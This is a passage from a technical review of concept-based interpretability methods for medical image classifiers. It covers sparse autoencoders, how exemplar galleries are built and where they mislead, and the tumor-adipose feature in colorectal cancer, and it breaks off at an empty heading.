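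They also applied the method to a network that recognizes 50 kinds of animals. They started with 70 vectors and had 53 left after removing near-duplicates. Many were shared between species. One vector, for example, showed grass and was important for recognizing squirrels, rabbits and bobcats. ProtoPNet's separation cost discourages such a vector, but here the vector can reveal that a network relies on the background. Completeness fell sharply when they left out the first term, so vectors can be coherent and distinct without being sufficient for the prediction.

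A set of concepts can have high completeness and still make no sense to people. Yeh and colleagues note that this may indicate that the network relies on something hard to explain. They tested the method on shapes, animals and film reviews, but not on medical images.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

K-means assigns each patch to a single concept, even if the patch contains several kinds of tissue. A sparse autoencoder can assign several concepts to a patch because it represents each embedding as a sum of a few concept vectors from a large learned dictionary.

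The version that Witte, Lennartz and colleagues (2026), in *EXPOSE*, use has two steps. The first computes a list of activations s from the embedding z, and the second reconstructs the embedding from them:

s = ReLU(W_e (z − b_d) + b_e)

ẑ = W_d s + b_d

W_e and W_d are tables of learned numbers, b_e and b_d are learned constants, and ReLU replaces negative values with zero. Each concept has a row in W_e, which determines its activation, and a column in W_d, which is its dictionary vector. Training minimizes

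‖ẑ − z‖² + λ (s₁ + s₂ + s₃ + …)

The first part is the reconstruction error. The second is the sparsity penalty, which grows with the sum of the activations and so pushes most of them to zero.

As an example, take the embedding z = (0.6, 0.8) and three dictionary vectors, A = (1, 0), B = (0, 1) and C = (−0.6, −0.8). Let the constants be zero and the rows of W_e be the same three vectors. The inner products with z are 0.6, 0.8 and −1, so the activations after ReLU are 0.6, 0.8 and 0. The reconstruction is

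0.6 × (1, 0) + 0.8 × (0, 1) = (0.6, 0.8)

The reconstruction error is zero. With λ = 0.1, the penalty is 0.1 × 1.4 = 0.14. If the dictionary also contained the vector (0.6, 0.8), an activation of 1 for that vector alone would give the same reconstruction with a penalty of 0.10. Training therefore favors a separate vector for a combination of two simpler themes that often occur together.

Some sparse autoencoders keep a fixed number of the highest activations and set the rest to zero, instead of using a penalty. In the example with A, B and C, keeping only one activation would leave the 0.8 for B. The reconstruction would be (0, 0.8), with a squared error of 0.36. This version lets users set the number of active concepts directly, which λ controls only indirectly. Witte and colleagues tried five values of λ from 0.01 to 0.000001 and chose 0.00001.

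### From language models to pathology

Researchers used sparse autoencoders to study language models before applying them to pathology. An early pathology study, *Interpretability analysis on a pathology foundation model reveals biologically relevant embeddings* (Le, Shen and colleagues, 2024), first examined the 384 individual numbers in an encoder's embeddings and found that most mixed several properties. One number, for example, was higher for large cells, for cells that were not elongated, and for purple backgrounds. A sparse autoencoder with eight times as many concepts as the embedding had numbers, trained on 665,090 images from three organs, gave concepts that were easier to recognize. Some showed red blood cells or mucus, but others showed blur, surgical ink or cutting damage.

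The largest such dictionary in pathology is PICASSO, by Kim, Kaczmarzyk and colleagues (2026), in *Dissecting and directing pathology foundation models*. It was trained on embeddings of more than 120 million patches from 32 cancer types, each embedding consisting of 1,280 numbers from the Virchow2 encoder. The dictionary has 40,960 concept vectors, and each patch activates only 30 of them. About 10,000 vectors are active in more than one patch in a thousand, so roughly three-quarters are rarely or never used. Training took about 14 hours on one graphics processor.

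With 30 active concepts, PICASSO's reconstructions account for just over 80% of the variance in the embeddings, more than PCA or k-means do with the same number of components. However, the comparison favors PICASSO because it can use a different 30 of its 40,960 vectors for each patch, while PCA must use the same 30 for all patches.

The missing variance could still affect predictions. Yeh and colleagues warn that neural networks can be very sensitive to small changes, so a small reconstruction error doesn't guarantee the same prediction. Kim and colleagues checked this by giving the reconstructed embeddings to classifiers for several clinical tasks. The predicted probabilities barely changed, with a divergence below 0.01, where 0 means identical. Together, the 30 concepts keep nearly all the information those classifiers use, although this doesn't show that each concept has a clear meaning.

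Two pathologists described each concept by looking at the patches that activated it most. When the patches were not enough, they used images from a generator that converts embeddings back into pictures. For example, raising the activation of a lymphocyte concept produced images with more of these immune cells.

SCALE, the pathology system from the first section, has a dictionary of 12,288 vectors. Qin and colleagues found that changing a single activation often altered other features of the tissue or damaged the image. They got better pictures by moving the whole pattern of activations toward that of typical patches. SCALE and PICASSO use different encoders and dictionaries, so it is unclear why their results differ. Even if a dictionary vector has a consistent gallery, changing its activation may affect more than one feature.

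### Using the concepts to study a classifier

Kim and colleagues used PICASSO to examine a classifier that detects breast cancer in lymph nodes. They ranked the concepts by their contribution to the prediction and removed them in that order. Removing the top five changed the prediction from tumor to normal in more than 80% of 1,000 images. The top concept showed sheets of large cancer cells, which is what a pathologist would look for.

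Kim and colleagues also studied a classifier that predicts mutations in the gene EGFR from slides of lung cancer. Two of its most influential concepts showed hobnailing, where tumor cells bulge into the space inside a gland. Across 530 patients, these concepts correlated modestly with the mutation (0.19 and 0.33). They describe hobnailing as a previously unrecognized marker of EGFR mutations, but say the finding needs to be confirmed in other patients.

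In another experiment, the researchers deliberately trained a tumor classifier on data where tissue folds occurred with normal samples. When the folds occurred with tumors instead, the classifier found only 61% of the tumors. Switching off five concepts for tissue folds raised this to 95% without retraining. Finding those concepts took 2,000 labeled patches, half with folds and half without. Although sparse autoencoders learn without labels, people may still need labels to find a particular concept.

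Witte and colleagues looked for concepts that revealed which of two scanners had made an image. They used a dictionary of 3,840 vectors to predict whether prostate cancer would return. Masking 3,500 scanner-related concepts raised the average AUROC on four unfamiliar types of slide preparation or scanning from 0.609 to 0.622, compared with 0.614 for the original embeddings. The improvement is small, but it was achieved with only the remaining 340 concepts. In Sun and colleagues' ProtoMIL of 2025, a different method from the ProtoMIL described above, experts choose which concepts to mask.

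Sparse autoencoders also work outside pathology, though the evidence is weaker. In *CXR-LanIC*, Tang, Zhong and colleagues (2025) applied a related method to whole chest X-rays. They trained 100 networks with 15,000 concepts each, but report that about 5,000 remained after filtering in one place and 500 to 1,000 in another. They had not yet named the concepts or had radiologists review them, but planned to do both. The networks also received the text of each radiology report, so a concept might respond to the report's wording as well as to the image.

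### Choosing between the methods

The table compares the three methods, with CLEAR-HPV and PICASSO as the examples of clustering and sparse autoencoders.

| | Clustering | Completeness-aware method | Sparse autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concept vectors | 10 | 53 for animals, after removing near-duplicates | 40,960, of which about 10,000 are in regular use |
| Active concepts per patch | 1 | Any number above a threshold | 30 |
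| Main goal of training | Centers close to their patches | Correct predictions from activations | Accurate reconstruction |
| Labels needed | None for clustering, but HPV labels for the attention weights | One label per image | None |
| Main choices for the user | Number of clusters, use of attention | Number of vectors, threshold, K, λ₁ and λ₂ | Dictionary size, number of active concepts |

The completeness-aware method suits questions about a single classifier, because it searches for concepts that preserve that classifier's accuracy, and a new task requires a new search. A sparse autoencoder can be reused for many classifiers that share an encoder, but most of its concepts will be irrelevant to any one of them. In *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Medical Image Representation Learning* (Wesp, Holland and colleagues, 2026), ten concepts recovered up to 87.8% of the performance on later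 tasks.

More concepts also mean more patches for people to review. With ten exemplars per concept, they would have to review 100 patches for CLEAR-HPV and about 100,000 for PICASSO's regularly used concepts. Ranking concepts by their influence on one classifier, as Kim and colleagues did for tumor detection, makes the task manageable, but lower-ranked concepts may go unexamined.

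## How exemplar patches are chosen and displayed

To build a concept's gallery, Qin and colleagues rank SCALE's training patches by their activation for that concept and keep the ten highest. Choices like this can affect the classifier itself. Sun and colleagues' *Prototype-Based Multiple Instance Learning for Gigapixel Whole Slide Image Classification* (2025) introduced ProtoMIL, in which experts look at exemplar patches to decide which concepts to mask. A misleading gallery could lead them to remove a useful concept or keep a harmful one.

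### Building a gallery step by step

A careful procedure has six steps:

1. Choose a probe set, the collection of patches from which the exemplars will come. It should cover many patients, hospitals and tissue types, because a gallery cannot show a theme that the probe set lacks, however strongly the vector responds to it.
2. Compute the activation of every patch in the probe set, using the model's own formula. A different formula can change the ranking, and leaving out some patches, such as those with low attention, hides whatever the vector responds to there.
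3. Rank the patches by activation. Without a ranking, people would pick patches by eye and tend to pick those that fit their expectations. If each image has many locations, the ranking also needs a rule for combining them. *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation* (2022) compares two such rules. Adding up the activations favors images that show the concept in many places, while taking the maximum favors images with one strong spot, which can be harder to interpret.
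4. Remove near-copies, such as overlapping patches or repeated scans of the same tissue. Otherwise the gallery may show one gland ten times, and its accidental features will look like part of the concept.
5. Keep one patch per patient. A slide with 13,500 patches can fill a gallery by itself, and readers then cannot separate the concept from that patient's staining or scanner. A limit per slide is not enough if patients have several slides. The gallery should also state how many patients the top 100 patches came from, because the limit would otherwise conceal that a vector responds mainly to one person's tissue.
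6. Show the top K patches with some surrounding tissue, and outline the part that the network received. Without the surroundings, a patch an eighth of a millimeter across can be hard to recognize. Without the outline, readers may assume that the network used tissue it never saw.

Gamble and colleagues followed the fifth step when they took each of their ten patches from a different case.

### Why one patch is ambiguous

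After projection, a ProtoPNet prototype has a single source image. Suppose that image shows a cluster of small, round, dark purple cells. The prototype might respond to the cells' color, their shape or the texture they form together. A second exemplar with equally dark but elongated cells would make it unlikely that the prototype responds to roundness, and a third with pale cells would make color unlikely too.

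In *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020) showed people photographs that strongly activated one channel of an image-recognition network, then asked which of two new photographs would also activate it strongly. People were right 73% of the time after seeing one photograph, and 91% after seeing nine with very high activations and nine with very low ones, compared with 50% for guessing. Showing more photographs and adding low-activation ones each improved accuracy.

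ProtoConcepts, which Ma, Zhao and colleagues, in *This Looks Like Those*, introduced in 2023, built several exemplars into the prototype itself. It replaced the single point with a ball around a center and limited the activation so that all patches inside the ball got the same value:

activation = the smaller of log((d² + 1) / (d² + ε)) and log((r + 1) / (r + ε))

Here d² is the squared distance from the center and r is a learned radius. With r = 0.5, the score is limited to about 1.10. Patches with squared distances of 0.1 and 0.4 would get 2.40 and 1.25 from ProtoPNet's formula, but the limit gives both 1.10. A patch at 0.8 gets 0.81 from either formula. Because all patches in the ball get the same score, any training patch inside it can serve as an exemplar, and projection becomes unnecessary.

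Two loss terms shaped the balls. One pulled several prototypes of the correct class toward each training image, whereas ProtoPNet pulls only the closest, so that more balls would contain training patches. The other penalized large radii. Ma and colleagues warned that overly large balls would mix unrelated themes. In a network with 202 prototypes, a starting radius of 4.0 left only 61 balls containing patches, and removing the empty balls lowered accuracy from 85.4% to 81.5%. A starting radius of 4.5 left 188 balls containing patches, and accuracy stayed at 85.2%.

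In one example, ProtoPNet matched a male ruby-throated hummingbird to a single image of a red throat, which suggested that the red color was decisive. ProtoConcepts matched the bird to several patches. Some showed red throats and others gray, but they all shared a gray head and the transition to a white breast.

Ma and colleagues also ran a user study in which crowd workers saw explanations for the two most likely species in each of ten photographs and guessed which one the network had chosen. They were right 62.1% of the time with ProtoConcepts, which shows several patches, and 51.5% with ProtoPNet (p = 0.003). Switching to several patches left classification accuracy about the same. Ma and colleagues tested the method on birds and cars, and noted that mammograms may contain patterns for which no word exists.

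### What the top ten leave out

Several exemplars can still mislead if they all come from the top of the ranking. Suppose a vector is active on 2,000 of the 20,000 patches in a probe set. Of these, 300 show pools of mucus, with an average activation of 5, and 1,700 show loose connective tissue, with an average of 1.5. The gallery contains the ten patches with the highest activations, and all ten show mucus.

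Connective tissue appears in 85% of the active patches, but a reader who saw only the gallery, which covers 0.5% of them, would conclude that the vector detects mucus. Connective tissue also supplies 63% of the total activation (1,700 × 1.5 = 2,550 of 4,050), so it contributes more than mucus if a classifier averages this activation over all the patches. Ten patches drawn at random from the 2,000 active ones would include one or two with mucus on average.

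*Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, 2023) found that people do generalize poorly from extreme exemplars. The study used the same kind of test as Borowski and colleagues, with more than 1,900 participants and nine networks. When the test photographs also came from the extremes, people chose correctly about 80% of the time. For two of the networks, Zimmermann and colleagues then took the test photographs from the 99th, 95th or 85th percentile of activation and left the exemplars unchanged. Performance dropped sharply even at the 99th percentile, which is rank 200 in the example above.

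Some of that drop is unsurprising, because the two test photographs now differed less in activation. But the channels people understood best in the easy test were not reliably the ones they understood in the harder test. So a clear, uniform gallery is weak evidence that a reader knows what a vector responds to at ordinary activations.

*CLIP-Dissect* (2022), a method that labels parts of a network automatically, gave a similar result without a user study. Its labels fit randomly sampled images from the top 0.1% of activations well, but images from the top 1% and 5% often showed something different. Labels for simple properties such as color fit these lower-activation images better than labels for complex objects did. The probe set contained few images of each complex object, which may explain part of the difference.

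Images with middling activations can also reveal a shortcut that the top exemplars do not. O'Mahony, Nikolov and O'Sullivan (2024), in *Towards Utilising a Range of Neural Activations for Comprehending Representational Associations*, trained a network to recognize squares, ovals and hearts. In about 60% of the training images, the shape's position matched its class; squares, for example, were on the left. The six images with the highest scores for "square" were all large squares, with no apparent tendency to be on the left. Of six random images with scores near zero, three were other shapes on the left and two were squares elsewhere. The network had partly confused "square" with "on the left". This is a small demonstration on artificial images, but in medical data the scanner or hospital could be correlated with the diagnosis in the same way.

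*Don't trust your eyes* (2023) reports that people can also deliberately construct networks whose galleries of most activating real images give a false impression of what a unit does.

### Random patches and several activation levels

In *Predicting biochemical recurrence of prostate cancer with artificial intelligence*, Pinckaers, van Ipenburg and colleagues (2022) used random patches rather than the top-ranked ones. They trained networks to predict how soon prostate cancer would return after surgery, using round tissue samples 0.6 millimeters wide. To see what one network had learned, they cut the samples into patches and grouped the patches' embeddings into 15 clusters with k-means. A pathologist then described 25 random patches from each cluster without knowing the patients' details or the network's predictions.

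The clusters from samples with the worst predicted outcomes showed mainly Gleason pattern 4 and some pattern 5, including cribriform growth (sheets of tumor cells with sieve-like holes). Clusters from samples with the best predicted outcomes showed mainly pattern 3, with well-formed glands. This agreement with established grading is more convincing because the patches were chosen at random and the pathologist did not know which clusters the network associated with a bad outcome.

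The ranking of the clusters is less informative because Pinckaers and colleagues scored each cluster by the predictions for the whole samples its patches came from. Harmless connective tissue would get a bad score if it usually lay next to aggressive tumor. Only one pathologist described the patches.

Patches from near a cluster's center, like those in Gamble and colleagues' galleries, look more alike and are easier to name, while random ones show how varied the cluster is. A random sample can still miss a theme. If a theme appears in a fraction f of the cluster's patches, the probability that none of n random patches shows it is (1 − f)ⁿ. For a theme in 10% of the patches, that is 35% with ten patches and 7% with 25. For a theme in 5%, it is still 28% with 25 patches.

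Random sampling is simple with k-means because every patch belongs to exactly one cluster. For vectors with graded activations, a gallery is better if it includes random patches from several activation levels. The table shows one way to do this for the vector that is active on 2,000 of 20,000 patches.

| Level | Ranks | What readers can check |
|---|---|---|
| Strongest | 1–20 | The clearest form of the theme |
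| High | 21–200 | Whether the theme continues below the top |
| Moderate | 201–1,000 | Whether other themes appear |
| Weak | 1,001–2,000 | What is just enough to activate the vector |
| Near misses | 2,001–2,200 | What is not quite enough |

If all 300 mucus patches outrank the connective tissue patches, the two highest levels show only mucus, and connective tissue first appears at the moderate level. Even the top 1% of patches would therefore have been misleading.

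The studies above support showing several levels, though none tested this layout on medical images. The evidence for near misses is less direct. Borowski and colleagues found that images with very low activations help, but those came from the opposite extreme. O'Mahony and colleagues' images with activations near zero are closer to near misses, and they exposed the shortcut. In a sparse autoencoder, all inactive patches have an activation of exactly zero, so researchers would have to rank near misses by the value before ReLU or before the selection of the highest activations.

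### When the network used more than the crop

Networks such as ProtoPNet process a whole image and then display a small part of it as the exemplar. To select this part, Chen and colleagues enlarge the 7 by 7 grid of activations to the size of the image, find the pixels at or above the 95th percentile, and draw the smallest rectangle that contains them.

The rectangle can be much smaller than the embedding's receptive field, the set of pixels that can influence it. Carmichael, Lohit and colleagues (2023), in *Pixel-Grounded Prototypical Part Networks*, point out that most of the networks used for this purpose have embeddings that each depend on the entire image. The smallest average receptive field among the networks was about 70% of the image. Enlarging the grid into a smooth heatmap adds to the problem, because it looks as if the network had scored each pixel.

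Pixels that can influence an embedding may still have little effect on it. Sacha, Jura and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretability Benchmark for Evaluating Spatial Misalignment of Prototypical Parts Explanations*, tested the effect by altering only the pixels outside the rectangle, in ways designed to lower the prototype's activation. In one bird photograph, the activation fell by 75%. In others, the rectangle moved to another part of the image. These are worst cases, and ordinary differences in background would rarely have such a large effect. But they show that the activation also depends on pixels outside the rectangle.

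Both groups propose remedies. Carmichael and colleagues build networks with smaller receptive fields, so that the outlined area contains every pixel that could have affected the activation. Sacha and colleagues process each training image twice, once with everything outside the active region masked, and penalize differences between the two activation maps. This made the explanations more stable in all four types of network they tested, but increased training time by about 40%.

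The problem is smaller for whole-slide images if the encoder processes each patch separately, because tissue outside the patch cannot affect its embedding. Pinckaers and colleagues isolated patches for a network trained on larger images by placing each 256 by 256 pixel patch on an otherwise empty 768 by 768 pixel image, so the pathologist saw all the tissue that the network had seen. However, the network had learned from complete tissue samples, so it may treat an isolated patch differently from the same tissue in its usual surroundings.

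### Real patches or synthetic images

Researchers can also generate images to illustrate what a network has learned. To make a class visualization, they start from an artificial image and repeatedly change it to raise the network's score for one class, while keeping the network fixed. The same technique works for a single channel or a concept vector.

In *Class visualizations and activation atlases for computational pathology* (September 2026), Gustav, Wolf and colleagues tested such images with four pathologists. They used UNI, a pathology encoder, with one simple classifier for nine types of colorectal tissue and another for 11 cancers. The pathologists tried to name the class shown in real and synthetic patches. They often recognized fat, lymphocytes, normal tissue and tumor in the synthetic images, but found it hard to tell muscle from connective tissue, and many cancer types were harder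 still. Real patches gave better results in all 42 comparisons of accuracy and agreement.

That result does not prove that real patches represent the network more accurately, because pathologists train on real tissue and the synthetic images' colors do not match real stains. Borowski and colleagues' test addresses the question more directly, because people had to predict the network's activations. They were right 92% of the time with real photographs and 82% with synthetic images. In *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, Zimmermann and Borowski (2021) asked people which of two covered areas would change a channel's activation more. People scored 68% with synthetic images and 60% with no images, and simpler displays worked about as well as the synthetic ones.

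A synthetic image can also blend themes that never occur together, while a varied set of real images would show them separately. *Multifaceted Feature Visualization* (2016) gives the example of a grocery store detector that responds both to storefronts and to rows of produce.

An activation atlas gives an overview through many generated images. Gustav and colleagues took patch embeddings from a middle layer of UNI and arranged them on a two-dimensional map with t-SNE, a method designed to keep similar items close together. They divided the map into cells, averaged the embeddings in each cell, and generated an image to match each average. For colorectal tissue, pathologists' labels for the cells agreed moderately, with a kappa of 0.58, where 0 is chance-level agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

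The atlas can show gradual transitions between themes, which separate galleries cannot. But distances on the map are unreliable because t-SNE mainly preserves close neighbors, and changing its settings can rearrange the map. Gustav and colleagues recommend using both kinds of image to audit a model, for example to look for staining artifacts, but not as evidence that the model is clinically correct. Real patches are the better default for a gallery, with synthetic images as a supplement.

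### A shortcut in chest X-rays

In *Visual concept ranking uncovers medical shortcuts used by large multimodal models*, Janizek, Xu and colleagues (2026) used galleries to find out what OpenFlamingo, a general-purpose model, relies on when it reads medical images. OpenFlamingo takes images and text as input and produces text. In one experiment, the researchers asked it to classify 400 chest X-rays, half of them normal and half abnormal, as one or the other.

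The visual concept ranking method starts from about 10,000 English words. CLIP, a separate network that matches images with text, scores how well each word fits each X-ray. Each word's concept vector is the direction in OpenFlamingo's internal activations that best predicts that word's scores. The method ranks the words by how much a small step along their vectors would raise the probability of the answer "abnormal". The researchers repeated the analysis with 25 random splits of the data and kept only words with a statistically significant effect.

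One of the top words was "wiring", which is not a medical finding. Its gallery made the word understandable by showing X-rays with pacemaker leads, heart-monitor cables and a pump that assists the heart. Like the chest tube in Wienholt and colleagues' example, these devices are signs of medical care. They are a likely shortcut, because a model can guess "abnormal" from them without finding any disease.

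Janizek and colleagues chose the exemplars by CLIP's scores for the word "wiring", so the gallery shows what CLIP associates with that word. OpenFlamingo's own vector might respond to something slightly different. The exemplars were whole X-rays, so readers have to work out that the images have devices in common.

A skin cancer experiment with the same method shows why it helps to check labels against images. Two important concepts were labeled "tattoo" and "Purpura/Petechiae" (bleeding under the skin), but their galleries showed the blue and purple ink that dermatologists use to mark a spot for biopsy. Janizek and colleagues then added purple dots to generated images of bare skin. The dots raised the model's score for "malignant" on darker skin whether or not the prompt included example cases, but on lighter skin only when it didn't. The researchers did not run a comparable test on the X-rays,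 such as removing the wires and running the model again, so the "wiring" shortcut remains a plausible hypothesis.

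## What specialists and non-specialists can read from exemplars

Interpreting a gallery involves four separate tasks: seeing that the patches share a theme, recognizing that theme in new patches, naming it, and knowing what it means for a patient. A programmer might notice that ten patches all show small dark cells beside large empty ones, and correctly pick out more examples, without knowing that the cells are tumor and fat. A pathologist could name the tissue but would still need survival data to know whether the combination matters for the patient.

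### Seeing what the patches share

Yeh and colleagues tested whether people can see a shared theme in patches, using the artificial images of shapes described earlier. Their 20 participants were graduate students with some knowledge of machine learning. For each concept vector, a student saw the ten nearest patches and chose the most common and coherent shape from a list of 15. Each student judged five vectors from each of two methods, and eight students judged each method.

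The table gives two averages per student: how many of the five shapes that determined the labels the student found, and how many of the student's five answers matched the most common answer for the same gallery. ACE is an earlier method that clusters pieces of images and keeps the clusters that most influence the prediction.

| Method | Relevant shapes found | Answers matching the most common one |
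|---|---|---|
| Yeh and colleagues' method | 5.00 | 5.00 |
| PCA | 3.88 | 4.38 |
| K-means | 3.75 | 4.75 |
| ACE with square patches | 3.00 | 4.63 |
| ACE with irregular segments | 2.75 | 4.75 |

The students mostly agreed with one another, even when they found few of the relevant shapes. Yeh and colleagues attribute the missing shapes to the galleries. Two of ACE's vectors showed the same shape, one of PCA's showed two shapes in all ten patches, and one k-means vector was the irrelevant one mentioned earlier. People can therefore agree on a gallery's theme and describe it correctly even when the theme is irrelevant to the classifier.

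The task was also easier than reading tissue. The shapes were simple, and the students had a list of every shape that could appear.

### Recognizing a theme in new photographs

Borowski and colleagues expected people familiar with image-recognition networks to do better on the test described above, in which participants predict which photographs activate a channel. In an experiment with 23 people, those who were familiar with such networks did not do significantly better than those who were not (p = 0.44). In a separate experiment, ten people did not do significantly better on channels that other researchers had singled out as easy to interpret. Both experiments were small enough that they could have missed modest differences.

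The experts in this study specialized in neural networks, and the photographs showed everyday things that people can recognize without special training. The result suggests that pathologists don't need to know how networks work to read galleries, but it provides little evidence about whether network experts can interpret tissue. The test photographs also had extreme activations, which made them easier to judge.

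People may also use exemplars to decide whether to trust a prediction. *HIVE* (Kim, Meister and colleagues, 2021) studied this with nearly 1,000 participants and four explanation methods, including ProtoPNet and ProtoTree, a network that arranges its prototypes in a decision tree. The prototype tests used bird species, which most people cannot tell apart, and hid the species names, so participants had to rely on the explanations, as laypeople looking at tissue would.

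When participants saw one prediction with its explanation, they tended to believe it. They found 60% of the explanations for wrong predictions convincing. When they had to pick the correct prediction from four for the same image, each with an explanation, they were right only about 40% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. People's judgments of how similar two image regions were also differed from those of the prototype networks. Participants still preferred a model with explanations, and would give them up only for an accuracy gain of between 6.2% and 10.9%.

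*On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* (2023) criticizes this design for using fine-grained ratings of vague qualities, which are unreliable because people use the scales differently. It also objects that HIVE hid the activation values and showed the prototypes separately for each class, which is not how many of these networks reach a decision. The hidden values matter because someone who knows that one match scored 6.5 and another 1.4 can discount the weaker one. Kim, Meister and colleagues left out such details after pilot studies. A full ProtoPNet explanation for one prediction has ten prototypes, each with a source image, a heatmap, a score and a weight, so showing everything might have overwhelmed participants.

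### Learning a tissue pattern from examples

Wulczyn, Steiner and colleagues (2021) tested recognition on real tissue in *Interpretable survival prediction for colorectal cancer using deep learning*. They had trained a network on slides and survival records to predict which patients with stage II or III colorectal cancer would die of the disease, without specifying which tissue features to use. For deaths within five years, the network's AUROC was 0.70 in one group of 1,239 patients and 0.69 in another of 738.

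To find out what the network's risk scores depended on, the researchers first used a regression to predict the scores from standard clinical features, such as age, tumor grade and spread to the lymph nodes. The regression explained only 18% of the variation in scores (R² = 0.18) in both groups.

They then applied k-means to embeddings of 100,000 tumor patches, each about half a millimeter wide. The embeddings came from a separate network that had learned to compare ordinary photographs. They tried between 10 and 500 clusters, and 200 worked best. For each patient, they calculated the percentage of tumor patches in each cluster and used these percentages to predict the risk scores. All 200 clusters together gave an R² of 0.73 in the first group and 0.80 in the second. The ten most useful clusters gave 0.57 and 0.61.

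The patches in one cluster had an average risk score of 2.76, compared with 0.97 for the next-highest cluster. Pathologists described them as small groups of moderately to poorly differentiated tumor cells next to a substantial amount of fat. Wulczyn and colleagues called this the tumor-adipose feature, or TAF.

Five people then tried to learn TAF from exemplars:

1. They studied 50 TAF patches, of which 25 were the closest to the cluster's center and 25 were random members of the cluster.
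2. They judged 50 new patches as TAF or not, and afterwards saw the cluster labels as feedback.
3. They judged another 200 patches, half of them random members of the cluster and half random tumor patches from outside it.

Two of the readers were anatomic pathologists, who specialize in examining tissue. They scored 87.0% and 90.5% on the 200 patches, and the other three scored 90.0%, 93.0% and 95.5%. This is good evidence that people can quickly learn to recognize a machine-found tissue pattern without years of training in anatomic pathology.

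The study by Wulczyn and colleagues is weaker evidence about laypeople. All five readers co-wrote the study and may already have known the feature well when they took the test. The paper calls three of the readers "non-pathologists" in one place and "non-anatomic-pathologists" in another, and a later paper lists one of them, David Steiner, as a board-certified pathologist. With so few readers, these three's higher scores don't show that pathologists are worse at the task.

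The test was also easier than everyday use would be. TAF was the most striking of the clusters, and the other patches were drawn at random from the rest of the tumor tissue, so few of them may have looked like TAF. Half of the test patches belonged to the cluster, which keeps false alarms from outnumbering correct detections. If TAF instead appeared in 2% of patches, and a reader was right 90% of the time whether or not it was present, the results would look different. Out of 1,000 patches, the reader would find 18 of the 20 with TAF but would also report it in 98 that lack it.

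### When the cluster and its description differ

The test counted an answer as correct if it matched the cluster label. The two pathologists agreed with each other on 93.5% of the patches, more often than either agreed with the labels. They made 26 and 19 mistakes on the 200 patches. On the 13 patches where their answers differed, exactly one of them was wrong each time, so the other 32 mistakes came from 16 patches that both got wrong. If their mistakes had been unrelated, they would have shared only two or three.

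Some of those 16 patches may have been hard to judge, but the pattern also suggests that the pathologists shared an idea of the feature that differed slightly from the cluster. Wulczyn and colleagues acknowledge that random members of the cluster may not show the feature pathologists identified.

Reitsam, Grosser and colleagues (2024), in *Converging deep learning and human-observed tumor-adipocyte interaction as a biomarker*, looked at the difference more closely. Members of this group had separately described a similar pattern, SARIFA, from their own work at the microscope. SARIFA requires tumor cells to touch fat cells directly at the edge of the tumor, with no scar-like tissue or inflammation between them. When they reviewed the published TAF patches, they found direct contact in:

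- all 25 patches closest to the cluster's center
- 16 of the 25 random patches in the study material
- 63 of the 100 TAF patches in the final test

None of the 125 practice and test patches from outside the cluster showed direct contact between tumor and fat. In many of the TAF patches without contact, a layer of other tissue lay between the two. In others, only mucus touched the fat, or the patch contained inflammatory cells or clusters of nerve cells that looked like tumor.

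A reader who saw only the 25 central patches could reasonably have named the theme "tumor touching fat". That name would have been wrong for 37 of the 100 TAF patches in the test.

The choice of name could also affect which patients count as high-risk. Reitsam and colleagues found TAF in 45 of 138 colorectal cancers without direct contact. Survival did not differ significantly between patients with and without TAF (p = 0.22 for death from any cause). Reitsam and colleagues suggest that direct contact accounts for most of the difference in survival, but a moderate effect could easily go undetected in a group of this size.

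### From a pattern to a prognosis

Exemplars alone cannot show whether a pattern is dangerous. Wulczyn and colleagues needed survival records to establish that patients with more TAF did worse. The percentage of TAF patches alone predicted death within five years with an AUROC of 0.66 in the first group and 0.68 in the second, close to the full network's 0.70 and 0.69.

TAF was associated with survival even among tumors in the same depth category. This is evidence against one explanation a pathologist might suspect, that TAF merely indicates a tumor has grown through the bowel wall into the surrounding fat, which doctors already record when they stage a cancer. Wulczyn and colleagues suggest several other explanations, including obesity, inflammatory bowel disease and an effect of fat cells on the tumor, but did not test them. Forming such hypotheses requires medical knowledge that the gallery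 does not provide.

*Pathologist Validation of a Machine Learning–Derived Feature for Colon Cancer Risk Stratification* (L'Imperio, Wulczyn and colleagues, 2023) tested whether pathologists could use TAF without the network. Two pathologists in Italy, with 8 and 12 years of experience in gastrointestinal pathology, studied the published patches and practiced on cases from their own hospital. They then examined slides from 258 patients under a microscope, without knowing the patients' outcomes, and recorded whether TAF was absent, present in one area, in several areas, or widespread.

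They initially agreed on 72% of patients when using all four categories, and on 90% (a kappa of 0.69) when judging only whether TAF was widespread. L'Imperio and colleagues cite kappas of 0.41 to 0.93 for tumor budding, an established warning sign, and 0.23 to 0.28 for tumor growth into lymphatic or blood vessels on ordinary stained slides.

The table shows hazard ratios relative to patients who had no TAF, adjusted for cancer stage. A hazard ratio of 2 means patients die at twice the rate. The ranges are 95% confidence intervals.

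| TAF | Patients | Death from any cause | Death from colorectal cancer |
|---|---|---|---|
| One area | 26 | 0.91 (0.46–1.78) | 0.62 (0.14–2.73) |
| Several areas | 31 | 1.00 (0.55–1.84) | 0.79 (0.23–2.74) |
| Widespread | 63 | 1.87 (1.23–2.85) | 2.29 (1.09–4.70) |

Only widespread TAF was clearly associated with worse survival, so someone who recognized the pattern in a single patch would learn little about the patient. The main planned analysis combined "several areas" with "widespread" and compared them with the rest. The difference was significant for death from any cause (1.55, interval 1.07 to 2.25) but not for death from colorectal cancer (1.86, interval 0.95 to 3.62), of which there were only 36 cases.

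Google's *Learning from deep learning* (2023) says this work is, to the company's knowledge, the first to show that medical experts can learn new prognostic features from machine learning. The result is more convincing because the two pathologists had not taken part in the original reader test. But they co-wrote the new study with several members of the original team, and all the patients came from one hospital.

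The feature's novelty is also debatable, since other pathologists had identified SARIFA, a similar pattern, without a neural network. The association with survival is more likely to be real because two groups found such similar patterns independently. A meta-analysis, *Direct tumour–adipocyte contact / Stroma AReactive Invasion Front Area (TAC/SARIFA)*, also links direct contact between tumour and fat cells to worse outcomes, although all the studies it includes were retrospective.

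### Should concepts have names from the start?

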